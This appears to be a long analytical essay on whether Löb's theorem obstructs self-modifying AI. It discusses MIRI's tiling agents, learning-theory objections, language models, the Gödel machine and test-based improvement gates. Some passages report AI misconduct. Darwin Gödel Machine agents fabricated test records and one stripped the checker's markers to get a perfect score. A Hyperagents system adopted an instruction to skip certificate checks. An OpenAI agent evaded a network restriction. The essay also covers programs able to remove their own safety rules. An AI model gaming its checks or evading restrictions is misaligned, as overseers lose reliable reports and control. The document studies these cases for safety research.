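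MIRI's more direct reply was that humans are weak evidence because they barely change themselves. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), Muehlhauser described giving up fundamentalist Christianity for scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he handled evidence. As far as anyone knows, his brain kept the same core algorithms, including the one that learns from rewards. Fallenstein added that people's values move within a narrow range. A committed environmentalist may reject environmentalism, but nobody comes to believe that morality requires all everyday tools to be triangular. She expected a self-improving AI to change its design far more than evolution has changed our brains in the last five million years.

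Her other reply was about reliability. Planning that usually works was enough for evolution, but she wanted an AI that would still have its original goals after billions of rewrites. A one in 100 billion risk of losing those goals at each rewrite would give the AI a 99 per cent chance of keeping them through a billion rewrites. Like Yudkowsky, she didn't think experiments could establish such a figure, and formal proof was the only alternative she knew of.

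One critic of the arithmetic asked why an AI should need billions of rewrites when humans need none. Another pointed out that the risk doesn't have to be the same each time. If it is 1 per cent for the first rewrite, 0.1 per cent for the second, 0.01 per cent for the third and so on, the total stays below 2 per cent however many follow. But this argument still needs a reason why the risk should fall so fast.

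Steinhardt suggested borrowing martingales from probability theory. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, whatever has happened before. Fallenstein worked out what this might mean for an AI. Let Xₜ be some measure of the AI's quality at step t, between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe that nothing can reverse. Suppose that the expected quality at every later step s is at least the present quality, given the information Iₜ available now:

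$$E[X_s \mid I_t] \geq X_t$$

Since X is never above 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. So the probability of avoiding catastrophe up to step s is at least Xₜ, however distant s is. An AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing. It can even take some risky steps, as long as a chance of improvement makes up for each risk. (Strictly speaking this is a submartingale, since the quality may also rise on average.)

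Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the aim, because it doesn't tell us how to measure the quality or how to keep it from falling. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful anyway. It suggests that designers should let an AI take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce its later risks. In the interview with MIRI, Fallenstein accepted that martingales allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but held that most rewrites would still need extreme confidence.

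Fallenstein may be right about the confidence, but her reply is about what designers should demand. It doesn't show that a capable reasoner gets stuck without proofs. In a later exchange with Steinhardt, she agreed that ordinary human reasoning shouldn't run into the obstacle, and doubted only that it was reliable enough for an AI's rewrites of itself. The argument from evolution therefore succeeds as an objection to the claim that the obstacle applies to every reasoner.

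Wei Dai raised a related question: if people can build an AI that shares their values without first solving the problem, why can't that AI work on the solution while it designs the next one? This is hard to answer for anyone who thinks the obstacle must be solved first, but the question depends on the first AI actually sharing our values.

### Every learning step changes the learner

Steinhardt also thought that MIRI's model separated self-modification too much from everything else, since almost any form of learning is self-modification. In the simplest kind of training, a single step looks like this:

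$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and L for its error on some data. The gradient ∇L shows how the error changes with each parameter, and the small number η sets the size of the step. The new parameters define a slightly different program. Training repeats this step many times without a proof that any of the new programs is safe. If self-modification caused the obstacle, learning should have failed at the first step.

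Readers of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* tried to separate learning from self-rewriting. One asked why a calculator doesn't count as modifying itself, since its internal state changes with every key press. Another answered in terms of Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which have a fixed table of rules and a tape that holds data. A calculator changes only what is on its tape, whereas a self-modifying machine would change its rules. A third reader objected that a universal Turing machine also has a fixed table, but can read another machine's rules from its tape and follow them. Those rules are data to the universal machine, but they are also the program it runs. Similarly, a neural network's parameters are data to the training program, but they determine how the network behaves. We therefore can't tell whether a change is learning or rewriting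 from where it is stored.

In the 2013 strategy conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky distinguished changing code from learning something new within a clearly defined set of algorithms, because each code change could be a critical failure. In the online discussion, a defender of the draft proposed to count only cases where an agent deliberately edits its own low-level algorithms. The commenter who had raised the argument from evolution tested this proposal with two examples. A person who forecasts the weather with a computer may improve the computer's program and expect that together they will forecast better. A person may also decide to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, where they used to rely on intuition. In both examples, someone deliberately changes how they reach conclusions and has good grounds to call the change an improvement, and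 Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this.

A better answer, also from a reader in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, focuses on what agents believe instead of on modification. The reader says the agents in the draft differ from ordinary learning systems because they have beliefs about how they will change. An ordinary learner gathers information because its designers built in a rule that information is good. A more sophisticated agent would gather it because it expects the information to improve its decisions. That expectation is a form of self-trust, and an agent that needed to prove it correct would face the Löbian obstacle.

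A network in training doesn't have to trust its next version, because the training program, rather than the network, makes the change. Errors also needn't build up as MIRI feared they would when a system rewrites itself, because the training program keeps comparing the network with outside data, and a later step can often repair the damage from an earlier one. This comparison can't correct faults that the data don't reveal, and its protection would disappear if the system could change how the training program evaluates it.

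In late 2024 a reader asked Demski why researchers shouldn't concentrate on systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed, even if what they learn becomes very powerful. He answered that when we don't understand the algorithms a system has learned, we can't rule out "inner agents which have opinions about recursive self-improvement". A network trained by a fixed rule might still contain something that reasons about its successors. This is a fair warning, but it gives no reason to expect such an inner agent to reason by proof.

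### Logic for stating a problem and for solving it

In Arbital's *Learning and logic*, Christiano separates two uses of logic. He begins by pointing out that a machine learning system needs a measure of success that somebody can observe or compute, whereas logic can state goals that have no such measure. Let f be a short program that takes far too long to run and outputs 0 or 1 for any pair of inputs. Given x, the task is to find a y for which f(x, y) = 1. The goal is precise, but a training program can't reward the right answer because nobody can run f to check it.

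One response is to build a system that stores its knowledge as logical sentences and derives new ones by rules. Christiano argues that logic is a good language for stating the problem but often "a terrible internal representation". For example, if we learn how some objects compare in size, we should picture them in a row, in order of size. The row shows how every pair compares, while a system that works with sentences may have to store or derive a separate inequality for each pair, or 45 inequalities for ten objects. Christiano wanted learners to discover the most useful representation and methods of inference for themselves, and he expected systems built on hand-written rules to fall behind.

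Löb's theorem is about what follows from a list of axioms, but a learner's conclusions depend on what its representation makes easy to recognize. Those conclusions may include statements that have no short proof and omit statements that do. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the claim that the Löbian obstacle applies to every reasoner.

Another response is to train a network on sentences simple enough to check and hope that it generalises to the hard ones. Christiano was sceptical, because we can't tell whether it is doing well on the hard sentences. He sketched an alternative in which two learners compete. P assigns probabilities to sentences, and A earns a reward for finding inconsistencies in P's probabilities. For example, P is inconsistent if its probability for φ differs from the sum of its probabilities for "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ".

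The rules of this game don't mention mathematical induction, but A can enforce it. Suppose P is confident of φ(0), and also that φ(n) always implies φ(n + 1), but doubts φ(1,000,000). A asks about φ(500,000), then keeps halving the interval in which P's opinion changes. After about twenty questions, A has found a number n for which P believes φ(n) but doubts φ(n + 1), which conflicts with P's belief that the first always implies the second.

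P will always have some inconsistencies, and training removes only the ones that A finds, so P becomes consistent only on the kinds of question that A prefers to ask. Christiano, who called the scheme extremely preliminary, thought this fault would make it useless unless it could be corrected. If other trained reasoners are like this, they will be consistent where training penalized inconsistency and unreliable elsewhere, but the argument for the obstacle requires them to draw particular conclusions about specific, very odd sentences.

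His remark that no effective techniques existed for pursuing goals defined in logic no longer holds, at least where the goal is to find a proof. A proof checker's result is easy to compute, so a training program can use it as a reward. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs for the Lean checker in this way, and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026, agents built on language models could write most of a large formal theory in Lean, as they did for Duclaux and colleagues.

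In a 2013 MIRI interview, Muehlhauser told Fallenstein that formal verification scales badly and takes many hours of human work, and he was surprised that she expected an AI to prove theorems about all its own parts. She thought future AIs would be able to turn their intuitions into long chains of boring lemmas without getting tired. The Lean project supports her on this, but it doesn't yet support her larger prediction that an AI will prove theorems about all its parts, since the programs the project analyses are tiny compared with a neural network. She expected theorems about a learned component to be modest. For example, an AI might prove that its image-processing algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, but rely on experience to believe that the algorithm recognises things correctly.

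In all these systems, the network proposes a proof and a separate checker, a small fixed program, accepts or rejects it. Yudkowsky had described such an arrangement in the conversation published by MIRI. He didn't care what produced a proof, as long as it wasn't a hostile superintelligence that could break out of its sandbox and destroy the rest of the system. The network can have inconsistent beliefs, or none at all about whether Lean is sound. Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what Lean's logic can prove about itself, but the network isn't Lean's logic. The checker doesn't solve Christiano's original problem in general, because if there is no manageably short proof that f(x, y) = 1, the training program still has nothing to reward.

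### Demski and Kosoy on reasoning before experience

Advanced learners may come to use logic even if nobody builds it in. Demski argued for something like this in a 2019 online debate with Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches AI alignment through the mathematical theory of learning.

Kosoy starts from what an agent should achieve and leaves open how it works inside. Her usual standard is a regret bound. Regret is the reward an agent misses because it has to learn. If the best available policy would earn r*ₜ on average at step t, and the agent earns rₜ on average, its regret after T steps is

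$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r^*_t - r_t)$$

A regret bound guarantees that this sum grows slowly in every environment of a certain kind. For example, if the sum after T steps is never more than the square root of T, the agent has missed at most 100 units after 10,000 steps, an average of at most 0.01 units per step. After a million steps, the average is at most 0.001.

Demski argued by analogy with prediction. An agent ultimately needs reward, but it also benefits from predicting what it will observe, a very different task that provides plenty of feedback even while the agent only watches. Demski suggested that reasoning about computations could help in a similar way. An agent that sets itself puzzles can improve before it meets a situation that requires the skill. If an agent learns the rules of chess and soon plays well, we suspect that it has been trying out games in its head. Once it knows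 the rules, it should need time to think more than it needs real games.

Kosoy replied that she could show why prediction helps, but not why logic does. The algorithms for which she proves regret bounds use posterior sampling. The agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, weighted by the probability it currently gives each one, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates the probabilities based on what happens. These algorithms therefore use models of the world because the models help guarantee good results. She knew of no comparable result for logic and said she would be very interested in being proved wrong.

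She also pointed out that no agent will run a program for more than a limited time. She didn't believe that using logic to learn about programs an agent can't finish running would achieve anything practical that a simpler method couldn't. Demski said he was thinking instead of an agent that tests its ways of reasoning on programs it can run, and could thereby learn to make good estimates for those it can't.

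Kosoy's own proposal, which she called half-baked, is Turing reinforcement learning. The agent has access to a computer and can ask it to run any program for a limited time. Its hypotheses can then state that some part of the world behaves like a particular program. Her main example has two programs that always give the same answers:

1. The first program is short but slow. Because it is short, the agent needs few observations to learn that the world follows it. But its answers come too late to be useful.
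2. The second program is fast but long. The agent would need a huge number of observations to learn directly that the world follows such a complicated rule.
3. In its free time, the agent uses the computer to learn that the two programs agree.
4. It can now put the two discoveries together and use the fast program to decide what to do.

The agent has gained from thinking in advance, as Demski wanted, but it hasn't proved anything. Its experience with the programs led it to believe that they agree.

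Kosoy took the same view of programs that read each other's source code, and called the model in which they search for proofs "poorly motivated". She would instead study a population of learners that meet in pairs, see each other's code and learn from experience how to interpret it. She also described a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program must always have an answer ready and the game stops at a random moment. A program can start with "cooperate", simulate its opponent, and then keep copying the opponent's latest answer. If the game is unlikely to stop early, neither player gains by abandoning this strategy when the other follows it. Two such programs can cooperate by simulating each other, without Löb's theorem, which FairBot needs to cooperate with its copy.

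Kosoy has the stronger case on which agents face the Löbian obstacle. Even if Demski is right that advanced agents learn from computations, it doesn't follow that their beliefs are closed under deduction or that they need proofs to trust themselves. Demski also granted that his attempts to model how humans estimate the truth of mathematical statements lead to infeasible algorithms such as logical induction, so humans must be doing something else.

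Regret bounds have a weakness too, because they allow early mistakes, and a low average regret doesn't help much if one bad rewrite can't be undone. Demski remarked that agents of this kind don't get things right on the first try. Kosoy answered that if learning theory proves something impossible, no agent can do it, however it works inside. That is true, but it means that experience alone may not be enough for any learner to reach the near-certainty Fallenstein demands about an untested rewrite.

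### How funders and MIRI came to see the research

In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project reached a verdict harsher than many of its reviewers' individual objections. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its technical agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund. It likened the papers under review to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It still gave MIRI 500,000 dollars. In 2017 it granted a further 3.75 million dollars over three years, after a respected machine-learning researcher reviewed logical induction very positively, but it remained sceptical overall. These judgements were about which research is worth funding, and they don't settle whether the obstacle affects learning systems.

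MIRI's priorities changed too. In 2018 it announced new lines of research that it would mostly keep private, and in 2020 it reported that they had largely failed to meet its hopes. By early 2024 it was putting policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

In late 2024, Demski wrote that he knew of no one else still working on tiling, and that he had lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem. Results about probabilistic agents seemed strong enough to him, and their solutions looked much less suspicious. He preferred proving that a whole system has certain safety properties to proving every action safe. He still expected reasoning similar to Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

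### Testing a language model against the conditions

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text and usually trained further to answer questions. To test it against the four conditions on a believer, we first have to define what counts as a belief. On one simple definition, the model believes φ if it answers yes to the question "Is it true that φ?", with the wording of the question fixed and any randomness removed from the model's answers.

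*Its conclusions are computably listable.* The model meets this condition easily. A program can put the question to the model for each sentence in turn and list the sentences that get a yes. If we limit the length of the answers, every query finishes in bounded time, so the program can also decide whether any given sentence is on the list.

*Its beliefs are closed under inference.* The model fails this condition, partly because it meets the first one so easily. A program can decide what the model believes, but no program can decide which sentences belong to a consistent set that contains the axioms of PA and everything that follows from them. The model's beliefs are therefore either not closed or inconsistent. If they were both closed and inconsistent, the model would answer yes to everything, which no useful model does.

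That doesn't quite settle the matter, because the argument about the lamp has only six steps, and a good model can write them all out if we ask it to reason step by step. But even after writing that the lamp is on, the model won't necessarily answer yes when we ask whether the lamp is on. That answer is a separate output, and it may be influenced by the many discussions in the model's training text that treat such arguments as paradoxes. A formal system has no such separate output, because whatever it proves is a theorem.

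A language model can handle sentences about its own answers, and Quine's trick with quotation, which lets a sentence refer to itself, works in English as well as in arithmetic. Given the sentence ψ, "if I would answer yes to this sentence, the lamp is on", the model could recognise what ψ refers to, so it has the necessary language. But while PA can check its own proofs by calculation, a model usually can't carry out the calculation behind its own answers, which may involve billions of parameters, so it has to guess what it would say.

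*It accepts its own acceptances.* Suppose the model answers yes to A, and we then ask whether it would answer yes to A. If A is easy, it will probably say yes, but nothing in the usual training forces the two answers to agree. The model might also endorse positive introspection as a general rule and still break it in particular cases. For PA, the corresponding condition is a theorem, so it has no exceptions.

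The second and fourth conditions therefore fail as general laws, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the model's answers. We could define belief differently, counting a sentence as believed only if the model assigns it a high probability, or only if it answers yes under several different wordings. This might change some details, but neither definition would make the model's beliefs closed under inference. The model may also have no general trust in its own answers to begin with. If we ask whether everything it would answer yes to is true, it will probably answer no, since people often describe AI systems as fallible. Answering no doesn't prevent it from answering other questions.

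The result is different if designers make the model's actions depend on a proof checker. Suppose a program uses a language model to propose actions and proofs, and carries out an action only if Lean accepts a proof that the action meets the goal. This program is a logic-based agent, however the network came up with the proof. The conclusions it acts on are theorems of Lean's logic, which satisfy all four conditions, so it faces the Löbian obstacle if it considers building a successor with the same checker and rule.

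## How do self-modifying AI systems accept changes, and does the obstacle reach them?

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected total reward. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, treat the design as the theoretical upper limit of self-improvement.

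Self-modifying systems in practice mostly test their changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but drops its requirement to prove that a change is beneficial before making it.

### A machine that waits for a proof

A Gödel machine's software has two parts. A problem solver acts on the world and collects reward, while a proof searcher looks for reasons to rewrite the software. The searcher works from axioms that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort into six groups. They describe the hardware, the rewards, the environment, the rules for handling probabilities and strings of symbols, the machine's initial state, and its utility u, which is the reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The search goes like this:

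1. The searcher runs programs that try to build proofs. Such a program can call up an axiom, apply a rule of inference, or turn a fact about the machine's present state into a theorem. Shorter programs get more running time.
2. A program can also propose a rewrite, which is a piece of code that would overwrite some or all of the software at a future time t₁.
3. The searcher checks whether the program has proved the "target theorem" for this rewrite:

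$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{do not switch at } t_1)$$

4. If the proof is valid and t₁ has not yet passed, the machine runs the rewrite at t₁. The rewrite can replace the solver, the searcher and even the axioms, but not the clock or the incoming data, which the hardware controls.

A machine that doesn't switch keeps searching and may find something better, so the right-hand side of the target theorem includes the value of further search. Schmidhuber's main result is that every rewrite the machine makes is therefore globally optimal, meaning that continuing to search would not have given a higher expected reward.

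Zhang and colleagues state this result assuming that the axioms are consistent, but the result requires sound axioms. Consistent axioms can still describe the environment wrongly, as in the example of the burnt-out bulb, and a valid proof might then lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite.

Löb's theorem matters when the machine has to rely on its own later proofs. Suppose a rewrite would only replace the proof searcher with one that is twice as fast. The rewrite helps only because the machine will find later rewrites sooner. The machine can prove that the new searcher will install only rewrites with a proven target theorem, but to count the benefit it also has to show that those theorems will be true. For theorems it hasn't seen yet, this requires the soundness schema for its own axioms, which a logic-based agent also needs but can't prove when it reasons about its successor.

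A better problem solver is easier to justify, because some of the gain arrives before any further rewrite. But both sides of the target theorem describe futures in which the machine may rewrite itself again, so the machine has to show that the difference between those later rewrites won't cancel the gain. Sometimes it might do this by proving that the later rewrites would be equally good in both futures, without proving that they would be good.

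The obstacle therefore causes a Gödel machine with sound axioms to pass up good rewrites, not to make bad ones. It can pass up a faster searcher, for example, which is one of the most useful changes a self-improving system could make. The optimality result doesn't solve this problem, because we prove it from outside the machine by assuming that the axioms are sound, which the machine cannot prove.

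### A machine that runs tests

Schmidhuber had used a less demanding standard in the 1990s. His success-story algorithm let a learner modify itself without proof, and undid modifications that were not followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, also relies on results. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

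1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with higher test scores are more likely to be picked, and so are agents with fewer offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent edits its own Python code to make the improvement, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

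The system keeps even a new version that scores poorly, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one several generations later. A version's score mainly determines how often the system uses it to produce further versions. The language model's parameters stay the same throughout, so the system improves only the program around the model.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves better editing tools and had started to produce several solutions and choose among them. The system gained less when it had no archive, and also when the agent that made the changes never improved.

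The developers also reported failures. Some agents wrote a fake record of running and passing tests, and later took it as evidence that their code worked. The developers then had the system try to fix this problem, and scored agents with a checker that looked for special markers in their records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the checker with nothing to detect. The developers found this because the archive kept a history of every change.

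The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the procedure never requires a parent to prove anything about its child and so doesn't need the soundness schema. Instead, the procedure tests each child directly, and will test that child's own children too. But passing the tests guarantees nothing about cases they don't cover, and the agent that removed the markers shows that a score can be wrong even about what it was supposed to measure.

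Bad changes can also persist. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a related system that can also change its procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that involved websites with self-signed security certificates. The system then added a permanent instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. In another study that Pu and colleagues cite, the scores used to accept updates rose while independently measured correctness fell.

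### The number of tests that a long series of rewrites needs

MIRI's researchers wanted proof because small risks add up over many rewrites. One critic replied that the risk could shrink with each rewrite, but gave no reason why it should. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes a selection rule under which the risk could shrink because the designers can run more tests each time.

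Suppose we compare a candidate with the current version on m fresh tasks. For each task we record the difference between their scores, which lies between −1 and 1, and we call the average difference Ȳ. If any real gain is good enough, the rule is to accept the candidate only when

$$\bar{Y} > b + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here δ is the greatest risk we will take of accepting a candidate that is no better in real use, and b allows for the difference between the tests and real use. In Lu's example, there are 16 tasks that each end in a win or a loss, δ is 5 per cent, and b is zero. The candidate then has to win at least 13 tasks. A candidate exactly as good as the current version would do so only about 1 per cent of the time, so the rule is stricter than the 5 per cent limit requires.

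Over a series of candidates, the total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks. If we allow a risk of δ/2 for the first candidate, δ/4 for the second, δ/8 for the third and so on, the total never exceeds δ, however many follow. Each later candidate needs more tests. With a total risk of 1 per cent and an average advantage of 0.1, the tenth candidate needs about 2,300 tasks, the thousandth about 140,000, and the billionth about 140 billion. This is a lot of testing, but the number of tasks per candidate grows only in proportion to the candidate's place in the series, counting rejected candidates.

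So experiments can keep the risk from chance errors low enough for billions of rewrites, which Fallenstein thought impossible. But her worry, like Yudkowsky's, was largely that a much more capable system would face situations unlike any in its tests. The term b in the formula accounts for this difference, and we can't learn how large b should be by testing more. Lu gives the extreme case of a test that always shows a gain of 1 when the true change is a loss of 1. If we set b to zero in that case, every further test makes us more confident that the change is an improvement.

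The tasks also have to be fresh. Suppose a hidden test consists of one task drawn at random from 100, and each of 100 candidates can do only one task, different for each candidate. Each candidate has a 1 per cent chance of passing. But if we try them all on the same hidden task, one is certain to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine reuses its benchmark from one generation to the next, so Lu's guarantee doesn't cover it.

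### A limit on every automatic gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, from October 2026, proves a limit for automatic gates, whether they rely on proofs or tests. A gate is a program that receives the current agent p and a candidate q, and always stops with a decision to accept or reject q. The agents are also programs. An agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever.

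The first theorem is that no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. To prove it, take an agent p that scores 0, and let q be a program that works as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the pair p and q. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets q refer to its own code.)
2. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. The gate has accepted something that is no improvement.
3. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1. The gate has rejected an improvement.

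Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it must always stop and be wrong about any given pair at most a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through all the possible choices and take the likelier answer. Hiding the gate's code makes a candidate like q harder to construct but doesn't prevent one from existing. A second theorem covers the easier task of picking one improvement from a list of candidates whenever the list contains one. Every program fails at this task for some lists, even if it can read the code that generates them. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human.

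This limit comes from the undecidability of program behaviour and doesn't involve Löb's theorem. Once we fix p, the first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges. The theorem rules out only a gate that never accepts a bad change and also never misses a good one. A gate can meet the first demand alone by rejecting every change, or the second alone by accepting every change. The Löbian obstacle is that a gate already allowed to miss some improvements also misses a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

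The Gödel machine has both problems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* shows that any gate that relies on proofs from sound axioms misses infinitely many improvements. To know that q improves on p, we have to know that q outputs 1 and that p never does. Running q can confirm the first, but if p runs forever, running it can never confirm the second. A program can list everything the axioms prove, but no program can list every p that never outputs 1, so some improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because we could add a finite number to the list by hand. This argument doesn't identify the missing improvements, but Löb's theorem gives us a better idea of where to look, among changes whose value depends on proofs the machine has yet to find.

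The paper compares q to real systems that exploit their evaluators, since q is good if rejected and bad if accepted. I find the comparison a little strained, because the coding agent that removed the markers was bad whether or not anyone accepted it, and a better checker would have caught it. The theorem shows that every gate fails in some case, but such failures could be very rare in practice.

We can avoid the limit by restricting what counts as an improvement. If the gate stops every program after T steps and considers only a fixed number of candidates, it can simulate them all and pick one that scores better within T steps. A candidate like q no longer works, because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps.

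But the gate may now accept changes that make the agent worse. Suppose an agent can do ten tasks, all too slowly to finish within T steps, so its score is 0 although its true score is 10. Each update makes it fast at one slow task but unable to do another, which raises its score by 1 and lowers its true score by 1. After five updates, its score has risen to 5 and its true score has fallen to 5, even though the gate worked correctly at every step and nobody tried to trick it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* suggests occasionally evaluating the agents with a larger time limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

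### Faster search or new abilities

The main theorem in Lu's paper instead concerns whether a new version of an agent that solves more tasks has only become better at finding solutions, or can now solve tasks that were impossible under the old version's rules.

The theorem assumes that each version has rules about what it may use and change, and a final checker that accepts only correct answers. If the new version can solve a task that the old version could not, its accepted record of the work must be one that the old rules didn't allow or the old checker wouldn't have accepted for that task. Lu calls this result elementary, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. The theorem is useful mainly because a higher benchmark score doesn't show which kind of change has happened.

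In a small example, each program has three logic gates. Two gates each combine a pair of inputs, and the third combines their results. Every gate is AND, OR or XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1). Under the old rules, the agent can change the first two gates, but the last has to remain AND. The agent can't build "both of the first pair, or both of the second pair" until it is allowed to change the last gate. That program should output 1 when the first pair is 1, 1 and the second is 0, 0, but AND, OR and XOR all turn 0, 0 into 0, so the final AND outputs 0.

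Better search reduced the number of calls to the checker but didn't change which tasks the agent could solve. For programs with eight inputs and no protected gates, an agent that tried candidates one by one needed an average of 1,094 calls. An agent that remembered each example a candidate had failed, and skipped later candidates that failed it too, needed about 10 calls to solve the same 2,187 tasks.

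This limit comes from comparing sets of permitted solutions, not from Löb's theorem or undecidability. Further results in the paper rely on unproven assumptions from complexity theory. Because Lu assumes from outside the system that the checker accepts only correct answers, the Löbian difficulty doesn't arise. A logic-based agent would need to prove the corresponding assumption about its own system.

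### Trust for a limited number of steps

Zhang and colleagues replace proof with simulation. Their self-improving program obtains its own source code by Kleene's theorem and then:

1. simulates that code for at most T steps,
2. evaluates the record of the simulation, and
3. writes a modified version, which runs next and does the same.

The evaluation covers only T steps, so it always finishes, and undecidability doesn't prevent this. The program requires only "approximate successor trust" over the same T steps and never tries to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

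This avoids the Löbian obstacle, but the paper doesn't quantify how approximate the trust may be or bound the risk of error. A perfect simulation shows exactly what a successor does on a given input for T steps, but it doesn't establish what the successor does at step T + 1 or on other inputs. By running the simulation, the builder also does that part of the successor's work itself, which is the difficulty A₁ had when it ran A₀'s search in advance. The agent that trades slow successes for fast ones would also pass this kind of evaluation at every step.

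The paper also proves that its framework can reproduce the Gödel machine. If the evaluator accepts only a valid proof of the target theorem, and the modifier searches for such proofs, the two designs make the same rewrites. The framework then inherits the Gödel machine's global optimality result, but also the Löbian obstacle. It can therefore use either proofs or simulation as its standard, but no version combines the guarantee of proofs with the ease of simulation.

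Another of its theorems is that such a program can reach any source code through a series of rewrites, and can therefore remove any safety rule in its own code. The proof uses a modifier that goes through all possible texts and an evaluator that accepts everything. A program with a stricter evaluator might never reach most of those codes, and one whose modifier changes nothing keeps its original code. So the theorem is better read as a claim about what this architecture allows than as a prediction. Still, the practical advice seems right. If a rule must never change, something outside the program has to enforce it, such as separate hardware or a person with a veto. An outside check can also approve the next version without needing to trust itself, though its designers still need some reason to trust it.

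### Simulated agents that simulate others

Apart from the Gödel machine, these systems don't have to prove anything about their successors. An argument from 2023 nevertheless holds that language models inherit the Löbian obstacle by a less direct route. A language model can play a character who plans and acts, which makes it a simulator of agents. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Simulating an agent is no different from creating one, so it carries the same dangers.
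2. A simulated agent may simulate further agents to solve its own problems. These may do the same, with no obvious end to the series.
3. The agents may compete for computing power, so one bad agent deep in the hierarchy could cause trouble for the rest.
4. A safe simulator therefore needs every level to share the right goals.
5. A formal guarantee of this would require each agent to approve the agents it simulates, which leads back to the Löbian obstacle.

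The first four steps are debatable but plausible. If they hold, a model that lets a harmful character act is partly responsible for whatever that character sets up. The fifth step depends on the word "formal". A language model writes a character's lines without first proving anything about the character, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from simulating agents, including good ones. The obstacle appears only if someone requires a proof that covers the whole hierarchy, with each level supplying the proof for the next.

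Even that person can avoid the obstacle if the hierarchy has a fixed depth. The agents at each level could use a weaker system than those above them, as in the chain from T₃ down to T₀, and a hundred systems are enough for a hundred levels. A real model produces limited text with limited computation, so it can't nest simulations without end. The 2023 argument already includes a limit on depth as an alternative to solving the obstacle, along with informal guarantees with high certainty. Both look more promising than a proof about characters in a language model, because nobody can yet state those characters' behaviour in axioms.

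### When the learning algorithm stays fixed

In late 2024, a reader put the opposite view to Demski: alignment may need only a system whose learning algorithm never changes, however much it learns. This seems right to me for a single model in training, because the training program changes the model whether or not the model approves. The 2023 argument doesn't refute this view, since a model can simulate any number of characters while its learning algorithm stays the same. The view is weaker as a description of how AI develops, because developers change their training methods from one model to the next and increasingly use AI to do it. Zhang and colleagues point out that today's self-modifying agents rewrite only the code around a model, but a laboratory as a whole also changes the model.

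In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the figures are rough. OpenAI's "Research acceleration", from the same month, describes a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities.

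Laboratories require much more ordinary evidence than a proof before they continue training. After one of its agents got around a network restriction during training in September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company said that it would resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. People can reach that confidence through tests, monitoring and outside review, and Löb's theorem doesn't stop them. They can also be wrong, particularly about a model that behaves differently once it is more capable than anything they have tested.
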